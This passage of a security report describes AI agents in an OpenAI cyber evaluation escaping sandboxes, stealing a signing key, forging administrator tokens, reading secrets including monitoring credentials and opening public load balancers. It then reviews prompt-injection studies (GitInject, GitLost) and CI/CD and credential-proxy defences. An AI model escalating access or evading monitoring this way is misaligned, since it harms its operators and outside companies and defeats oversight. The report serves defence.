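Six days after the agents' activity at Hugging Face ended, OpenAI's agents took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI treats this as separate from the Hugging Face intrusion, but both originated in the package proxy.

On July 13, agents exploited another flaw in the proxy and stole its signing key. Anyone with that key can issue tokens that the proxy accepts as genuine, including administrator tokens. The agents left the key in a part of the proxy's cache that callers could read without logging in. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found it there and issued themselves a new administrator token. The key still worked because OpenAI had not discovered the theft. Deleting rogue accounts would not have kept the agents out for long while they could still use the key.

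Other agents escaped a container running the proxy and took control of its host machine. From there they moved through the connected environment and became administrators of a Kubernetes cluster. They obtained tokens for three control planes: OpenAI's secrets service, its cloud identity service and the sandbox environment's CI platform. They read 956 secrets in the secrets service, about seven times as many as in the object at Hugging Face. These included the proxy's master keys and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

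The agents then used the stolen cloud credentials to create public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and distribute it among the machines behind them. OpenAI says this potentially exposed a limited part of the sandbox infrastructure to the outside.

The sandboxes' network restrictions could not stop this. A cloud network's boundary is a set of records that authorised programs can change through the provider's management interface. Anyone with a credential that allows them to create load balancers can open an entrance without attacking a firewall. The boundary was therefore only as secure as the machines and secrets-store entries that held such credentials, and some of those were inside the boundary.

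Monitoring detected the activity this time, but the response was slower than the agents. The monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about unusual use of the proxy's identities. The agents read the secrets at 14:43 and controlled a host machine by 15:59. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

### Which controls held

Some controls did refuse the agents, and the cases are instructive because the refusals were often specific to one identity.

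At Hugging Face, a GPT-5.6 agent obtained temporary credentials for the machine running a worker, which let it read details of that machine and the agent's own pod. Kubernetes denied its attempts to list more of the cluster or read the cluster's secrets. So Hugging Face's orchestrator had given the machine's identity a narrow role and the storage driver's identity a broad one. The narrow role worked as designed, but it could not protect the secrets because the agents reached them with other credentials. For the same reason, the 84 refused operations that Dubach counts against credential and key stores do not show that the secrets in those stores were protected.

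The agents also reached Hugging Face's pipeline. On July 13, one used a stolen key to change a private source repository, open a draft pull request and start the repository's CI workflow. A runner then executed the agent's code, which no reviewer had approved, and sent a signal to an outside address. Nothing from the change was merged, released or deployed to production. It is unclear how much the pipeline's controls did to prevent this, because OpenAI does not say who closed the pull request or whether the agent ever tried to merge it.

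According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. It also found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets and applications on its site. Modal reported that its isolation held, since the agents controlled one customer's container but did not get into the platform beneath it.

OpenAI's outbound controls stopped the agent that had escaped its sandbox on July 9 from contacting the internet directly. They failed only where OpenAI had made an exception for the proxy.

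### How the companies shut the agents out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A system that uses language models to sort security alerts linked several signals and flagged the compromise. Hugging Face closed the code-execution paths in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It had to rebuild the machines because the self-restarting pods would have survived the deletion of any single one.

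OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same incident. In *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, Satter, Seetharaman and Cai cite people familiar with the matter who say OpenAI noticed the hacking only well after Hugging Face had contained it. OpenAI told them their reporting contained inaccuracies but did not specify any.

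Early on July 20, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories on the proxy that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and terminated six of the agents' pods. They also blocked ExploitGym from running. At first they denied the sandboxes all outbound access, and they deleted the private links to the web cache. They blocked the sandboxes' access to the proxy, then removed the proxy from the environment.

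OpenAI also began fully rebuilding the compromised cluster, its managed Kubernetes service, its database and its storage. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model and of the models derived from it. Its first response, on July 5, was much more limited. OpenAI rebuilt the proxy with the known flaws closed and resumed cyber evaluations within two days.

### How the architecture changed

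OpenAI's new design assumes that any one sandbox, service or machine could be compromised by a new exploit. High-risk code must run inside a virtual machine, which separates it from the host more strictly than a container does. Separate network controls apply at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. Technical controls also prevent workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries, which addresses the creation of load balancers on July 19.

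OpenAI no longer allows high-risk workloads direct or transitive internet access. The main change is the ban on transitive access, since the old rule covered only a sandbox's own connections. High-risk workloads can still get cached internet material from a service that other research workloads may use to fetch live pages if OpenAI approves the case. The two kinds of workload therefore still share a service connected to the internet, and its safety depends on how strictly it keeps them apart and how tightly it limits what callers can make it do.

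Hugging Face's published changes are less detailed. Its disclosure lists stricter admission controls on its clusters, a broader replacement of secrets, and alerts that page a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The admission controls address the step from worker to host machine. The disclosure does not mention the broker, whose shared credential gave the agents their widest access. Giving each cluster its own credential would directly address that problem.

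The general principle in OpenAI's report is that several overlapping, independent controls should protect every security objective, covering prevention, detection and the limiting of damage. Independence is the hardest requirement to meet. If two barriers each fail against one attack in a hundred, and their failures are independent, both fail against one attack in ten thousand. But if both barriers make an exception for the same proxy, and the proxy fails against one attack in a hundred, the pair fails at least that often. These numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect, because agents that search for weaknesses don't produce random failures.

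The sandbox and the outbound controls were mostly independent, so breaking the first did not defeat the second on July 9. But both made an exception for the proxy, which removed that advantage. Detection had a similar weakness. On July 19, agents found the monitoring sensors' credentials in the same secrets service as everything else. OpenAI does not report that the agents used them, but an intruder who could switch off or mislead the sensors would have defeated both prevention and detection by stealing from that one service.

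OpenAI is also extending a system that examines the models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. The company says the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim is made in hindsight, and an early alert only helps if someone acts on it. On June 27, the on-call staff let the run continue after an alert because they saw no need to stop it. A new rule for severe alerts may therefore matter more. Teams are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

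According to CyberScoop, OpenAI considers the incident as much a failure of alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend) as of security. Its tests suggest that better instructions could be part of the remedy. With the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products, the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold in some experiments. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack, so a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven attacking. That could be enough to cause a similar incident, because a single agent found the 14 user tokens and made them available to all the others.

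## How can a CI/CD pipeline be separated from the agents that use it?

On July 13, 2026, one of OpenAI's agents changed a Hugging Face repository, and the repository's pipeline ran the agent's code before anyone had reviewed it. Ten months earlier, an attacker had used the same weakness, without an AI agent, against hundreds of projects. GitGuardian (2025) discovered the campaign, which it named GhostAction, through a suspicious workflow file in the Python library FastUUID. An intruder had added the file after taking over a maintainer's account. GitGuardian then found similar files in 817 repositories, pushed from 327 accounts, and counted 3,325 stolen secrets.

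The intruder needed only an account that could write to the repository. FastUUID's legitimate workflow used its publishing token only in the step that released new versions, but the repository made the token available to any workflow file, including a newly added one. The intruder could then send the token out over the runner's open internet connection. GitGuardian doesn't know how the intruder got into the accounts.

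GitGuardian found no malicious releases, but some developers confirmed that attackers were using their stolen cloud keys and database passwords. A second wave of about 500 commits on September 9 reached only 14 new repositories and otherwise hit projects from the first wave, so the intruder evidently still had access to some of the maintainers' accounts. An agent with permission to push code has the same kind of access as those maintainers, and anyone who redirects the agent can use that access.

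### GitInject: attacks on agents in working pipelines

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject, a test framework that measures how often outsiders can redirect an agent inside a pipeline. For each test, it creates a temporary repository with a real workflow, submits the attack as an issue or pull request, and lets GitHub run the jobs. It then checks what changed and deletes the repository. A language model judged outcomes that leave no trace in the repository, such as a review that misses a flaw, and the researchers checked each reported verdict.

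The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack applied to every workflow. Of the 23 attempts, 15 succeeded, including five of the ten aimed at credentials. They ran each attack five times, and on GitHub the runs always gave the same result.

How instructions reached the agent made a large difference. Coding agents load certain instruction files from a project when they start and treat them as the owner's orders. When a pipeline checks out an unmerged contribution, it also checks out the contributor's version of those files. Both attacks that used these files succeeded against seven of the nine models tested. Six of the nine resisted every attack in the text of an issue or pull request. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the attacks by both routes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview resisted those in the text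 but followed those in the files. Newer models may do better. Five runs are too few to prove resistance, since an attack that fails all five times could still have a true success rate of up to 43%.

The researchers repeated two of the attacks on GitLab and on Hugging Face's pull request agent. Both succeeded through the instruction file in every run. Stealing a token through the pull request text failed on GitHub and GitLab but worked in all five runs on Hugging Face, so the platform around a model affects the result too.

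Isbarov and colleagues then tested different defences against nine attacks delivered by pull request, and counted how many of five ordinary review tasks still worked with each defence in place.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks that worked (of 5) | Attacks that worked (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Not leaving the repository token on the runner's disk | 5 | 6 |
| Restricting the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
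| Removing instruction files from the contribution | 4 | 3 |
| The three defences above together | 4 | 2 |
| Accepting contributions only from trusted authors | 4 | 0 |
| All four defences together | 3 | 0 |
| Letting the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 |

GitHub's standard checkout step saves the repository token to disk by default. Turning this off takes one line and had no downside in the tests, so the researchers recommend it for every repository. The author filter stopped all nine attacks because they came from outsiders, but it would not stop an instruction file that somebody had already merged. Limiting the agent to giving advice prevented automatic merging, but the attacker could still corrupt the advice.

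Companies can't rely on simulated tests to find these weaknesses. One study tested 69 attack routes in live pipelines and compared the results with the predictions of three existing simulators. Fourteen routes worked in the live pipelines. One simulator missed ten of them and the other two missed all fourteen, because the simulators do not reproduce the files and settings of a real runner.

### One job reads and another acts

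Microsoft (2026) advises that no agent workflow should combine untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Microsoft had found a flaw in Anthropic's agent for GitHub Actions that exposed a secret from such a workflow. The agent's shell commands ran in a sandbox without the job's secrets, but its file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox and could read an API key. Anthropic blocked this access six days after Microsoft reported the flaw. Removing the key from the job would have protected it despite the flaw.

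The usual way to follow Microsoft's rule is to split the work into two jobs. Suppose the online shop from the earlier example wants an agent to sort incoming issues. An unprivileged job, which has no secrets and can't write to the repository, runs the agent. The agent reads the issue and returns one of 20 labels and one of three priority levels. A privileged job then applies the label and priority if both are on the permitted lists. This second job never reads the issue and contains no language model.

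An attacker who fully controls the agent can still choose among 60 results, so the issue may get the wrong label. But one result carries only log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits, of information. A random 40-character token of letters and digits contains about 238 bits, so if the agent found one, it could leak the whole token in a free-text comment but not in a single result.

The separation fails if the privileged job treats the agent's output as anything other than data. If the job inserts that output into a command or gives it to a second agent with more access, injected instructions can pass from the unprivileged job to the privileged one. Code is much harder to check than a label, because no list can contain every acceptable change. The unprivileged job can test the code, but somebody still has to decide whether to merge it.

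GitHub already keeps some jobs separate from a repository's secrets. When an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of a public repository, the normal trigger runs the workflow without those secrets. Another trigger runs the workflow in the main repository's context, where secrets are available. Isbarov and colleagues had to switch Google's workflow to this trigger before it could review outsiders' changes, because the agent needs an API key. Teams that want an agent to review such changes automatically therefore have a practical reason to give up the separation.

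### Disposable runners

A disposable runner is a machine that the platform creates for one job and then deletes. Malware can't remain there to attack the next job, and a later job can't find credentials that an earlier one left behind. On a permanent runner, an intruder can wait for a deployment job and steal its credentials. InfoQ (2026) reports that GitHub runs the agents in its agentic workflows in short-lived environments to prevent such persistence.

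Deleting the machine after a job doesn't protect the secrets the job receives while it runs. In the GhostAction attack, jobs ran on GitHub's machines and sent the secrets out before GitHub deleted the machines.

Caches can also connect jobs on separate machines. A pipeline often saves downloaded libraries and build results so that later jobs can start faster. An agent's job that can write to a cache the deployment job restores may be able to change what the deployment job runs. Privileged jobs therefore need caches that unprivileged jobs cannot write to. Isbarov and colleagues cite earlier work that combined prompt injection with cache poisoning and credential theft.

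### Separate identities for building, signing and deploying

Building, signing and deploying require different permissions, so an intruder gains less if each step has its own identity. The build identity can read source code and upload an unsigned package. The signing identity can sign that package after checking its digest, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, against the build record. The deployment identity can install signed packages but can't create or sign them.

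Someone who steals the deployment identity can then install an old signed version, perhaps one with a known flaw, but can't install their own program. Someone who controls the build is harder to stop, because the signing service will sign a malicious package if its digest matches the record. The signature shows where the package came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the program is safe.

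These identities also have to be separate within the pipeline service. In its March 2026 security roadmap, GitHub (2026) announced plans to bind secrets to specific branches, environments and workflow files. A workflow that someone has modified or unexpectedly added would then receive no secrets, which would have kept them from the workflow files that GhostAction added. GitHub also plans to stop giving everyone with write access the right to manage secrets. It aimed to release a public preview of these controls within three to six months.

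### Protected branches and approval before production

A protected branch accepts a change only after the required reviews and tests. Many pipelines also define a production environment with its own secrets and approvers. A deployment job that uses this environment has to wait until one of the approvers approves it.

A pipeline needs both branch protection and environment secrets that require approval. If a company protects only its main branch, a workflow on another branch may still start and receive repository-wide secrets. That workflow can't get the production key without approval if the key is stored as an environment secret. GitGuardian's advice after the GhostAction attack included reviewing workflow changes and using separate secrets for each environment.

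A team can also require a maintainer to approve an outsider's contribution before the agent reads it. Isbarov and colleagues point out that refusing approval blocks every attack they tested, but once the maintainer approves, the agent is as exposed as it would be without this step. The maintainer therefore has to check the contribution for hidden instructions, which takes much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

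Approval rules can also miss some of the ways a job can start. After GitHub began requiring approval for every workflow run that its Copilot agent triggered, *Copilot or Coconspirator* found that other people could still trigger workflows Copilot had written. A rule for agent-written code has to apply no matter who starts the run.

### Egress allowlists and deployment by pull

An egress allowlist, a list of permitted destinations for outbound traffic, would have stopped GhostAction's jobs from sending secrets to the attacker's server. But GitHub's hosted runners allowed unrestricted outbound access when GitHub published its roadmap. GitHub planned to preview a firewall within six to nine months. The firewall would run outside the runner's virtual machine, so an intruder with full control of the machine could not change it.

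An agent can still send stolen data to an allowed destination. One that is allowed to contact GitHub can post a secret in a comment there, and the Mythos 5 agent described earlier published its malicious package on an ordinary public index. GitHub's planned firewall can also restrict the kind of request, so that a job can download packages but not upload them. But a job that has to post comments can still post private data in them.

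Companies can also switch from push to pull deployment. In the usual push arrangement, the pipeline uses a cluster credential to install new versions. With pull deployment, a program inside the cluster, such as Argo CD or Flux, watches a repository that describes what should run and applies any change it finds. The pipeline no longer needs a cluster credential, and the cluster doesn't have to accept connections from it.

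With pull deployment, anyone who can change that repository can decide what runs in production, including an agent that can merge changes without review. The program that applies the changes also needs broad permissions in the cluster, which an intruder would gain by taking it over. Pull deployment removes one valuable credential from the pipeline, but it needs strict branch protection and, ideally, a signature check before installation.

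### Logging in without a stored key

Not every deployment can work by pull, because some jobs have to change databases, networks or other cloud resources directly. These jobs can use workload identity instead of a permanent cloud key, usually through a standard called OpenID Connect. With GitHub and a cloud provider, the login works as follows:

1. An administrator configures the cloud account to recognise GitHub's identity service and creates a role with permission to deploy. The role's trust policy lists which jobs may use it.
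2. When the deployment job starts, it asks GitHub for an identity token. The workflow must have permission to make this request.
3. GitHub signs a token that is valid for a few minutes. It contains claims such as the repository, the branch or environment, and the service that should accept the token.
4. The job sends the token to the cloud provider and asks to use the role.
5. The provider verifies GitHub's signature, checks the expiry time and intended recipient, and compares the claims with the trust policy.
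6. If everything matches, the provider issues a temporary credential with the role's permissions, for example for one hour.

The separation depends largely on how the policy treats the subject claim, which identifies the job. Suppose the shop's GitHub organisation is called `shop` and has 60 repositories. An administrator could write the subject rule for the production role in any of these ways:

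| Subject rule | Jobs that can obtain the production credential |
|---|---|
| `repo:shop/checkout:environment:production` | Checkout jobs that enter the production environment |
| `repo:shop/checkout:*` | Any checkout job with permission to request a token, on any branch |
| `repo:shop/*` | Any such job in any of the 60 repositories |

The asterisk in the lower two rules matches anything. If a job on an agent's branch doesn't use the production environment, its subject claim contains the branch name instead of the environment name. The top rule rejects this claim, but the other two accept it, so the job gets the production credential without approval, even if a person must approve every job in the production environment. An agent that can edit workflow files could create such a job. Under the broadest rule, so could an agent in a repository unrelated to the checkout program.

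The exact rule also depends on the environment's settings. If the production environment has no approvers and accepts jobs from any branch, any workflow in the checkout repository can use it and obtain a subject claim that matches the rule. Engineers therefore have to check both the cloud's trust policy and GitHub's environment rules, even when the credential is short-lived, because a short lifetime doesn't stop the wrong job from getting it.

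### GitHub's architecture for agentic workflows

GitHub combines several of these separations in Agentic Workflows, its system for recurring agent jobs. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse permitted channels. In an ordinary GitHub Actions job, all components share the same secrets and network access, so GitHub runs the agent in a separate container.

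A compiler turns a plain-text description of the task into a workflow with explicit permissions. Under the strict settings, it rejects write permissions for the agent and wildcard entries in the list of allowed websites. It also pins outside components to exact versions, so later changes to them can't enter the workflow unnoticed.

Before the agent starts, one job checks who triggered the run and another cleans the incoming text, for example by removing links to unapproved sites. GitHub's *Security Architecture* also describes an integrity filter that hides content based on who wrote it and whether anyone has vetted it. In public repositories, the default setting shows the agent only content from owners, members and collaborators. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that filtering by wording alone becomes harder over time because attackers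 learn to rephrase their instructions.

The agent runs with read-only access to the repository. Its web traffic passes through a proxy with a list of permitted domains. A separate API proxy attaches the language model's key to the agent's requests, so the agent doesn't hold the key. Another container, the tool gateway, holds the credentials for the agent's tools. GitHub warns that the API proxy does not authenticate individual programs inside the agent's container. Malicious code there could therefore use the model through the proxy, even though it couldn't read the key.

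The agent can only propose comments, issues or pull requests. It submits them in a structured format, and the system stores them until the agent finishes. The system then checks the proposals against fixed rules. For example, a workflow might allow at most three pull requests per run. The system can also remove links or known secrets from the text. Separate jobs make the approved changes, each with only the permissions it needs. The job that posts a comment can write to issues but can't change code.

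Before those jobs start, another AI agent looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, this detector also uses the workflow's context to distinguish legitimate actions from attacks. It has no write access, and by default the workflow stops if it reports a threat. But it normally uses the same AI engine as the agent it checks, and it reads the original prompt as well as the output. An instruction that misleads the working agent may therefore mislead the detector too. The fixed limits on permissions and numbers of changes are more dependable, because they don't rely on a model interpreting text correctly.

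GitHub says the design's guarantees depend on the runner's virtual machine, the container software, the firewall, the API proxy and the tool gateway. The gateway can start new containers on the runner, so a flaw in it could be especially serious. The threat model excludes covert channels, which carry information by means not designed for communication. GitHub adds that custom steps and integrations need a separate security review. Adding a step with a powerful token can undo much of the separation.

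### GitLost: a leak through a permitted comment

In July 2026, the security company Noma published GitLost, an attack on Agentic Workflows. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a workflow that ran whenever someone assigned an issue. Its agent could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and propose public comments. Hidden instructions in an issue caused it to post the contents of a private file in a public comment.

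The agent used its permitted read access, and a separate job posted the permitted comment, so the agent needed no stolen credential or direct write access. Filters for passwords and keys are poorly suited to such a leak because an ordinary document doesn't look like a secret. An egress allowlist wouldn't have helped either, since the document left through GitHub. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma tested only its own repositories and attributed the leak to the combination of broad read access and public comments. Neither article reports how Noma had set the integrity filter.

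The most reliable fix is to prevent an agent that responds to public issues from reading private repositories. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted by InfoQ, describes the contents of such repositories as "one well-crafted issue away from public". GitHub had announced in March that it would add controls based on whether information is public or private. A rule that keeps private information out of public comments would address GitLost directly, whereas limiting the number of comments would not.

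### What does an approval cover?

A person who approves a deployment often sees one workflow file, but the job may load dozens of others. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, gives the example of a workflow that runs the infrastructure tool Terraform. The workflow file contains the command, but other files determine which servers and permissions Terraform creates. If someone changes those files after the approval, checking the workflow file won't reveal the change.

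Hossen examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories. Of these, 542 changed at least one file that the approved job would read, and 296 of those (54.6%) left the approved workflow or policy file unchanged. All were part of ordinary development. One repository accounted for 130 of the 296, and Hossen chose only projects whose jobs load other files, so the percentage doesn't describe GitHub as a whole. Still, checking only the approved workflow or policy file can miss a large share of relevant changes.

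After the approval, Hossen edited a local copy of one project to add permission to write to a storage bucket. In another, a one-line change cut the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. Both edits passed a check of the approved file.

Hossen calls an approval sound if it covers every repository file that the job is configured to read, and exact if it covers those files and no others. Approving a whole commit and then running exactly that commit is always sound, because the approval covers every file in the repository. Hossen recommends this wherever possible. If the job instead checks out the latest version of a branch after the approval, it may run something the approver never saw.

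Tying an approval to a whole commit doesn't work for standing approvals, such as permission for an agent to run a certain command for several weeks, because any later edit would end them. In Hossen's sample, an approval tied to A would need renewal on about one commit in ten. The rate ranged from about 2% of commits for policy files to 47% for workflow steps stored in the same repository.

An agent can't be relied on to list all the files an approval should cover. Hossen asked two coding agents to create approval records for four cases. Their records covered all the audited files in 59 of 62 runs, but two records for a Terraform deployment included none of its 42 Terraform files. In 16 runs on that deployment, the agents listed five different sets of files. Hossen recommends that the approval system calculate the fingerprint itself and take the list of files from the deployment tool or a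 reviewed manifest.

Approving the whole repository would still not cover the outside packages, third-party actions and runner software that a job loads, so these need separate controls. GitHub's roadmap includes a lock file that records the exact version of every action a workflow uses, directly or indirectly. The file would prevent a supplier's altered action from entering unnoticed, as the altered Trivy scanner did, but it wouldn't show whether the recorded version was safe.

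### Harmful code that passes review

All these controls let approved code through, so a harmful change can reach production if the reviewer misses it. Microsoft found an attempt to exploit this in a copy of a major documentation project. An outsider used what looked like a feature request to instruct an agent to propose code that would have stolen login sessions from visitors to the documentation site. The agent could open a pull request but not merge it, so the attack would have worked only if a person or an automatic process had accepted the change. Microsoft believes the attacker was testing the method.

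AI reviewers can help find such code, but attackers can target them too. In one GitInject test, a contribution included a security flaw and an instruction file that narrowed the scope of the review. Anthropic's agent missed the flaw but found it when the researchers removed the instruction file. A company can reduce this risk by loading the reviewer's instructions from the protected main branch instead of the contribution. The company also needs people to review sensitive changes, which becomes harder as agents produce more of them.

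### How does official guidance compare?

*Defending Continuous Integration/Continuous Delivery (CI/CD) Environments* (2023), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers many of these measures. It recommends short-lived credentials, least privilege, network segmentation and a second developer's approval for every code change. *Strategies for the Integration of Software Supply Chain Security in DevSecOps CI/CD Pipelines* (2024), by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds more detail about builds and deployment, including signed evidence of how a pipeline produced its software.

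This advice also applies to pipelines with agents, but the rule about a second developer needs to be applied more strictly. The rule is meant to stop someone with one stolen developer account from adding malicious code. If a developer can assign a task to an agent and then approve the agent's change, an intruder with that developer's account can do the same, even though the change is recorded as having two participants. The reviewer must therefore be someone other than the person who directed the agent.

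The older documents also predate the widespread use of agents that treat text in an issue as instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate's 2026 guidance covers such agents and limits them to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that labels issues through two separate jobs fits that limit, but an agent that can edit deployment workflows does not, even if a person has to approve each deployment.

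## How can agents use credentials without reaching the secrets store?

A deployment job usually needs one credential for a few minutes. An agent that spends an afternoon on the online shop's code may need a key for the language model, a token for the repository host and a password for a test database. If the agent can read these credentials, anyone who hijacks the agent can read them too. Engineers can avoid this by letting the agent use a service without seeing its credential. They can also divide the secrets store so that one stolen login gives access to only a small part of it.

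### Four ways to supply a credential

Many teams put secrets in environment variables, which *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* describes as a widely used convention for agent skills (add-on packages of instructions and scripts). *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) points out that these variables hold several services' secrets in one place, and that reading them leaves no trace in file-access records. Keys in configuration files are no safer. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of the build tool Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malware also used AI tools already installed on those machines to search for secrets.

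An agent can instead log in to the secrets store and fetch each secret when it needs it. This keeps secrets out of workflow files and lets an administrator replace each one in a single place. But Infisical's *How Agent Vault Works* argues that a secrets manager protects a credential only until the application receives it, which isn't enough when the application is an agent. Infisical makes a credential proxy, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. An intruder who controls the agent can read what it has fetched and use its login to fetch anything else its policy allows. Some set-ups even put fetched secrets back into environment variables, using a helper program from HashiCorp, which makes the secrets store Vault.

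A third arrangement is workload identity, such as when a deployment job logs in with OpenID Connect. The agent still holds a credential, but only briefly.

In all three arrangements, the agent can both use a credential and reveal it. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) makes the same point about agents that hold keys directly. A credential proxy separates these two abilities by running outside the sandbox and attaching the credential to the agent's requests after they leave it.

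| Arrangement | What an intruder in the sandbox can copy | How long the copy works elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets in environment variables | Every secret in the session | Until someone replaces it |
| Secrets fetched at run time | Every secret the agent's login may read | Until someone replaces it |
| Short-lived credentials for a workload identity | The current credential, and new ones while the intruder remains | Until it expires |
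| Credential proxy | A placeholder that only the proxy accepts | Not at all |

Under all four arrangements, an intruder who controls the agent can do whatever the agent is allowed to do. The arrangements differ in what the intruder can steal and use later from another machine.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the company's hosted agent service first ran the model's code in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get the model to read its own environment. An attacker could then use the stolen tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered issuing narrower tokens, but that would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with them, so it moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach instead.

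Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. The analysis found that 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for delegating limited access.

### One request through a credential proxy

Suppose the shop's agent needs to read the open issues about the checkout page. The proxies that various companies and researchers have built differ in detail, but the request would follow roughly this route:

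1. When the session starts, the platform gives the sandbox a placeholder token, which identifies the session and works only at the proxy.
2. The agent sends its request to the proxy, with the placeholder where the real token would go.
3. The proxy looks up the placeholder to find out which session sent the request and which service it may use.
4. The proxy checks the request against its rules. The healthcare system in *Caging the Agents* (2026), for example, limits the destination, the number of requests and the amount of data in each one.
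5. The proxy fetches the repository token from a vault that the sandbox can't reach.
6. It replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request to GitHub over an encrypted connection.
7. GitHub returns the issues, and the proxy passes them to the agent and records the request.

An agent that bypasses the proxy has no valid GitHub token, so it can see only what is public on GitHub. It could still send stolen data to another site, so the sandbox also needs egress control.

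In some systems the agent doesn't have to be told about the proxy. NanoClaw, a system that runs agents in containers, sends their web traffic through a gateway that inserts the credential matching the destination. Such a gateway has to decrypt an encrypted request before changing it, so it can also read the data the agent sends.

The proxy must also check responses, because many services let a client create a new access token and return it in the response. If the proxy permits that request, the agent receives a real credential without seeing the original. Engineers therefore need to block requests that create credentials, or give the proxy a token that can't create them.

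Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a proxy made by their employer, Corvic AI. A program in the sandbox made an authenticated request to GitHub without containing a token. The researchers did not find the credential in the program's environment variables, its outgoing request or twelve common file locations. Three outside services that echo whatever they receive did not return it. OpenAI's API rejected a request as unauthenticated, which indicates that the proxy had not sent the GitHub token there.

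All 16 checks gave the expected result. They show that the proxy kept the credential out of the places where an agent would normally look, but not how well it would withstand a determined attack. Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects from a permitted site to another address, or permitted destinations that an attacker controls.

One connection failed because the proxy sent the key for an economic data service in a request header, but the service required it in the URL. No secret leaked, but such faults matter for security because the quickest fix is often to give the agent the key.

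### How long does a stolen credential stay useful?

A token that is valid for a time L and stolen at a random moment stays usable for L/2 on average. If a company replaces a key every 90 days and the old key stops working when the new one arrives, a stolen key stays usable for an average of 45 days. A stolen 15-minute token stays usable for an average of 7.5 minutes, which is 8,640 times shorter.

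Even a short average can leave enough time for an attack. Five minutes were enough in the leaked-secret case that Microsoft disclosed. The last column shows how often a stolen token would have at least five minutes left.

| Lifetime of the credential | Average time left after theft | Chance that at least five minutes are left |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | Almost 100% |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 99.7% |
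| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 92% |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 67% |

The averages apply only if the thief has no influence over the timing. At Hugging Face, the intruding agent requested its 24-hour tokens itself, so it had the full 24 hours to use each one.

HashiCorp's *Vault Agent and Vault Proxy quick start* explains that clients have to renew their tokens or log in again because the tokens expire. An intruder who controls a client can also do this to keep getting new tokens. If the intruder controls the client for three days and gets a new 15-minute token just before responders regain control, the access lasts three days and 15 minutes. The short lifetime means responders don't have to find and cancel that last token, but it doesn't shorten the three days.

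Delinea counts twelve steps in the escalation at Hugging Face. The agent read a credential in ten of them, and in the other two it used something it had already read to obtain new tokens. Replacing the tokens more often would not have stopped the escalation while the agent could still repeat the reads.

Some sessions also contain a refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens without logging in again. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, calls it "a long-lived secret by another name" in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*. A 15-minute access token offers little protection if a 90-day refresh token is stored beside it.

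Thakker recommends tying each token to the machine or container that requested it. In Ganesan's design for doing this, the agent's machine keeps a private key in secure hardware, and the service accepts a token only with a fresh signature from that key. An intruder who copies the token can't use it on their own computer, even before it expires. An intruder who is still on the agent's machine may be able to request signatures, so the design also requires a person to approve high-risk actions. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation.

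### Why should signing keys never leave their hardware?

Services usually check a token's signature to decide whether it is genuine. Anyone with the signing key can therefore make tokens for any user, with any permissions and any expiry date. If a company replaces its signing key once a year, someone who copies it at a random moment can forge tokens for six months on average, even if genuine tokens expire after 15 minutes. OpenAI's agents forged an administrator token this way with the key they stole from the package proxy.

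The security company LevelBlue cites Storm-0558 as an example of the same problem. The group used a stolen Microsoft key to forge tokens in 2023. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Ryan Galluzzo of NIST says that a compromised signing key makes attacks much harder to detect and deal with because the forged tokens look legitimate.

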